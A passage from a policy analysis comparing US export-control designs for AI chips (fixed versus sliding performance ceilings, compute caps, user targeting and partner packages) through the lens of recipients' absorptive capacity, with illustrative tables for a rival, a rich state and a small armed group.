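A looser version of frontier denial would let the permitted performance rise as chips improve. Triolo prefers this "sliding scale" to Washington's other two options, which he describes as banning all exports of advanced AI hardware and chipmaking tools to China or keeping the existing thresholds. He would define "advanced" as Nvidia's Rubin generation, which follows Blackwell, or even as Feynman, which he expects in 2028. Officials would review the thresholds regularly with advice from a standing panel of technical experts. BIS would stop spending its time on smugglers of older chips such as the A100 and H200.

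The choice between a fixed and a sliding ceiling matters more each year. The table is based on the assumptions that the best chip doubles in power every two years, in line with a long-run trend that Anthropic cites, and that the buyer's chips start at half the power of the best.

| Year | Best chip | Buyer's chip under a fixed ceiling | Buyer's chip under a sliding ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
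| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

After four years, the buyer's chips are an eighth as powerful as the best under the fixed ceiling but still half as powerful under the sliding one. Anthropic wants the gap to widen, and cites an estimate that by 2027 countries limited to older chips could pay ten times as much to train a model. Triolo thinks chips at a fixed ceiling soon stop being advanced, while American companies lose the sales that pay for their research and Chinese chipmakers gain customers. How much a fixed ceiling withholds depends on how fast those chipmakers improve, and it will withhold very little once Huawei can mass-produce chips as good as the ceiling allows.

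A sliding scale does not depend on how well a buyer can use the chips. If permitted chips always had half the performance of the best ones, a buyer could match any number of the best chips by buying twice as many. A rival with spare engineers would therefore put more AI into use each time the performance ceiling rose, unless officials also limited the number of chips. The January 2026 rule on the H200 limits the number, with a cap that rises with American sales, but its performance ceiling stays fixed until officials change it.

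### Putting the effort into adoption at home

Ding wants the United States to compete mainly by using AI better. He wants the government to train many more people to apply AI, beyond the small group who do advanced research. He also favours applied technology centres, which help ordinary firms adopt methods that others have developed. Congress created a network of this kind for small manufacturers in 1988. Only about a quarter of American businesses report any use of AI, so many more could benefit from such help, and no foreign government could undo the results.

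Washington could adopt these proposals without relaxing its controls, though. Colleges that train technicians don't compete with BIS for staff, and closing the bureau would pay for very little retraining, since the $450 million it requested for 2027 is less than $3 per American worker. The controls cost more in lost sales, but that revenue would mostly fund chip companies' research, not AI in hospitals and repair shops. When chips are scarce, exports might even slow AI adoption at home, which is why sellers of the H200 must show that their American customers won't wait longer.

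The case for relaxing denial therefore needs its own justification, and its main weakness is timing. A rival with idle engineers could use extra chips within months, whereas American training programmes would take years to produce results. Ding's confidence that China will be slow to use what it gets is also based largely on figures from before ChatGPT.

### Limiting total compute

If the amount of compute determines how many people and agents can use AI at once, a government could cap a country's total compute and pay less attention to the quality of each chip. Few people openly propose a cap for this reason. The AI Diffusion Rule's national allowances would have capped many countries' compute. Anthropic supported the rule, but the concerns it stated were smuggling, Chinese model training and keeping data centres in the United States.

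The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has moved towards this design by capping H200 shipments and requiring licences for large rentals. Other countries have a reason to cooperate, because BIS warns that those which tolerate evasion of the rental rule may face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the American export control system.

A cap would make users ration AI, as some already do because of its cost. Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that Salesforce, a large American software company, now limits how many tokens its staff can use each month. A country under a cap would presumably also give up its least useful applications first.

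This is a serious weakness if the aim is to hold back China's military, since Beijing would hardly start by rationing the PLA. Such a cap would also look like an attempt to keep China poor. Triolo writes that existing controls appear designed mostly to slow China's economic development, which helps those in Beijing who want to break off economic ties. A cap on American chips also wouldn't cap China's total compute, because officials can't limit what Huawei makes and can only estimate what smugglers bring in.

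### Refusing particular users

Controls on military buyers, on the companies that integrate AI for them and on specific uses would do the least damage to ordinary commerce, but they depend on knowing who the buyer is. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) describes how easily buyers get around restrictions on named countries and companies. It cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the PLA, but the sales were legal.

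Spyware companies have done this for years. When Israel's export controls kept the firm QuaDream out of the European market, QuaDream set up a subsidiary elsewhere to reach European customers. The Atlantic Council wants governments to regulate the whole network of resellers, subsidiaries and investors, and to make companies disclose who really owns them. The council would begin by expanding BIS's Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions on a listed company to firms it owns. According to Triolo, BIS had suspended that rule by early 2026.

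The Atlantic Council also wants officials to track key people as they move from a restricted company to a new one. Of these proposals, this comes closest to controlling absorptive capacity, because experienced people take much of a firm's know-how with them. It may work quite well for spyware, where the same founders and staff keep reappearing. Tracking people would be much harder for military AI in China, where the PLA gave contracts to 1,560 organisations in two years and competent engineers are common.

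Even a perfect list of integrators would not stop them from using Chinese models on Chinese chips. Targeting users works best when they need something scarce that an American company supplies, such as a closed model or a server full of H100s. It works badly against anyone who can pose as thousands of people. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of Claude models.

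### Supplying partners with more than chips

The fifth design uses absorptive capacity to decide what to provide. Muhaj and Kennedy argue for it in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market* (2026). They write that the obstacle to AI in many emerging markets is "not only access to models but the preparedness to deploy them", meaning infrastructure, finance and institutions that can absorb it. They want the United States to sell cheaper, adaptable systems together with loans and help with implementation. Local cloud providers, telephone companies and software firms would do much of the integration, which would give them a reason to stay with American technology.

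*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) combines this approach with frontier denial. Egan wants the most advanced training to stay in the United States and its closest allies, while partners elsewhere receive useful applications and somewhat less compute. A government that can already get a good medical or farming system may feel less need for its own frontier data centre. She also wants safeguards to prevent the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in compute.

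Others would choose partners mainly for their reliability. In its comment *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, would give priority to countries that screen foreign investment, align their export controls with American ones and protect university research. Its criteria do not include whether those countries have the engineers to use the chips. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) favours revised country tiers, with better terms for partners such as India, Israel and Poland. It also favours deals that use chips as leverage with states that might side with either Washington or Beijing.

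The American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department now calls the American SI Exports Program, is the closest thing to this design in operation. It carries out an executive order from President Trump. Groups of companies offer packages that cover hardware, data pipelines and labelling, models, security and applications, and American diplomats present these to foreign buyers as a "menu". According to Stan, chosen packages get diplomatic support, faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing.

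IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported in July that the programme had received 78 applications, three times the internal estimates, and that officials worried about having too few staff. On 16 November Commerce named the first 33 groups, including one led by Salesforce. A second track opened on 30 November to applications from companies that want support for a single deal without offering the full range of technology.

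The data requirement is a sensible response to a common obstacle. The Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, an opinion piece, calls data pipelines the missing piece in many disappointing AI projects. But the required layers don't include training people or helping an office change how it works. A consortium may offer both, but it could apparently qualify with a package that leaves the buyer to find its own engineers.

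The programme also doesn't direct help to the countries that most need it. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) criticise officials for telling companies little about which markets to pursue or what foreign buyers want. The first project was in South Korea, which has plenty of engineers. Winter-Levy and Tawil would have officials ask whether a deal has a serious customer in a contested country, and a use that the customer would find hard to abandon.

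They also say that public support makes the most difference to deals that would not happen without it, but that those deals are the most likely to lack a sustainable business case. Absorptive capacity makes this trade-off harder, because a buyer that can use AI well will often buy it without help, while one that can't may leave expensive equipment idle. The best candidates for support are probably buyers that lack one thing a package can supply, such as a loan or a usable database.

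Smaller packages might help. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends varying the packages' size and contents and allowing cloud services run by American companies, so that a buyer would not have to operate its own data centre. It also recommends that packages help governments test models for themselves. Chinese companies already sell to less technically sophisticated markets. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) describes "AI in a box" offers from Alibaba and Huawei that combine chips, cloud services and trained models.

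Buyers also have to believe that the supply will last. In March 2026 Muhaj and Kennedy warned that governments do not rely on suppliers with unstable access rules for critical systems, and three months later Washington's order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. The United States faces the opposite risk when it helps train a partner's engineers. If the partner moves closer to Beijing, Washington can stop shipping chips and block access to a model, but the engineers will keep their skills.

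### Three recipients

The effects of the designs vary widely between recipients. Suppose, using invented figures, that each broad use of AI, such as scheduling repairs for an army or checking a ministry's tax records, needs 50 chips and some engineering support. One recipient is a rival with many engineers and 10,000 chips. Another is a rich state with few engineers and 100,000 chips.

| | Rival | Rich state |
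|---|---|---|
| Uses its engineers can support | 400 | 100 |
| Uses its chips can support | 200 | 2,000 |
| Uses running now | 200 | 100 |
| Uses running with 5,000 more chips | 300 | 100 |
| Uses running with engineers for 100 more | 200 | 200 |

The same 5,000 chips give the rival 100 more uses and the rich state none. An official guided by absorptive capacity should be stricter with the rival, even though the rival owns only a tenth as many chips. Absorptive capacity justifies looser chip controls only when a rival is short of engineers, though its advocates usually want looser controls. During the shortages of 2026, China's AI companies looked more like the rival in the table. The PLA might look more like the rich state, since its published complaints are mostly about data, training and organisation.

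Qatar resembles the rich state at least in its supply of chips. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the United States will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for the country through 2028, or about one for every ten residents. American companies will operate the data centres for up to 200,000 of these chips and will presumably bring engineers. The rest are for QAI, a national AI company. The announced conditions cover physical security, remote access and checks on customers.

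Those conditions matter because chips that a state can't use itself are available to others. A rival whose engineers lack chips would be eager to rent them, and would need only a small share. If all 300,000 chips were H100s, a Chinese company renting 760 of them, about a quarter of one per cent, would reach the threshold at which the data centre needs a licence. Low absorptive capacity therefore makes a state's own use of the chips less worrying but can make diversion more likely.

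The third recipient, a small armed group with an open-weight model, has almost no absorptive capacity in the usual sense. It has no ministries to reorganise and could not run a national health system however many chips it had. But it may need only a few competent people to break into a hospital's computers. A server with sixteen H100s has about 2% of the computing power that triggers the rental rule, and no export control can recall a model the group has already downloaded. A policy that exempted low-capacity users would exempt this group, even though the group may be the most willing of the three to do harm.

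The rich state could pose a similar danger. Its ministries might struggle to use a chatbot while its intelligence service employs one excellent hacking team, perhaps hired from abroad. Export control officials could leave the state's broad uses of AI unrestricted and still have good reason to keep a particular model from that team, so they would need to judge capacity separately for each dangerous use.

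| Design | Rival with many engineers and few chips | Rich state with many chips and few engineers | Small armed group with an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the best chips | Slows training, and broad use somewhat less | Changes its own use little | May delay the next open-weight model |
| Let the ceiling rise | Adds capacity with each rise | Changes its own use little | May bring the next open-weight model sooner |
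| Relax denial and promote adoption at home | Gives it a large, quick gain | Changes its own use little | Helps only if adoption includes better security for likely targets |
| Limit total compute | Slows broad use the most | Mainly reduces the surplus it could rent out | Almost no effect |
| Target users and uses | Hampers some military buyers | Can catch forbidden tenants and dangerous teams | Works only if a seller recognises the group |
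| Supply partners | Excludes it | Helps most if the package includes training | Excludes it |

These effects change as recipients learn. If the rich state trained engineers for another 2,100 uses, it would have enough engineers for 2,200 uses but enough chips for only 2,000. Each additional chip would then be worth as much to it as to the rival. An official who had approved the original sale because the state couldn't use the chips could refuse the next shipment, but the state would already have the first 100,000 chips.
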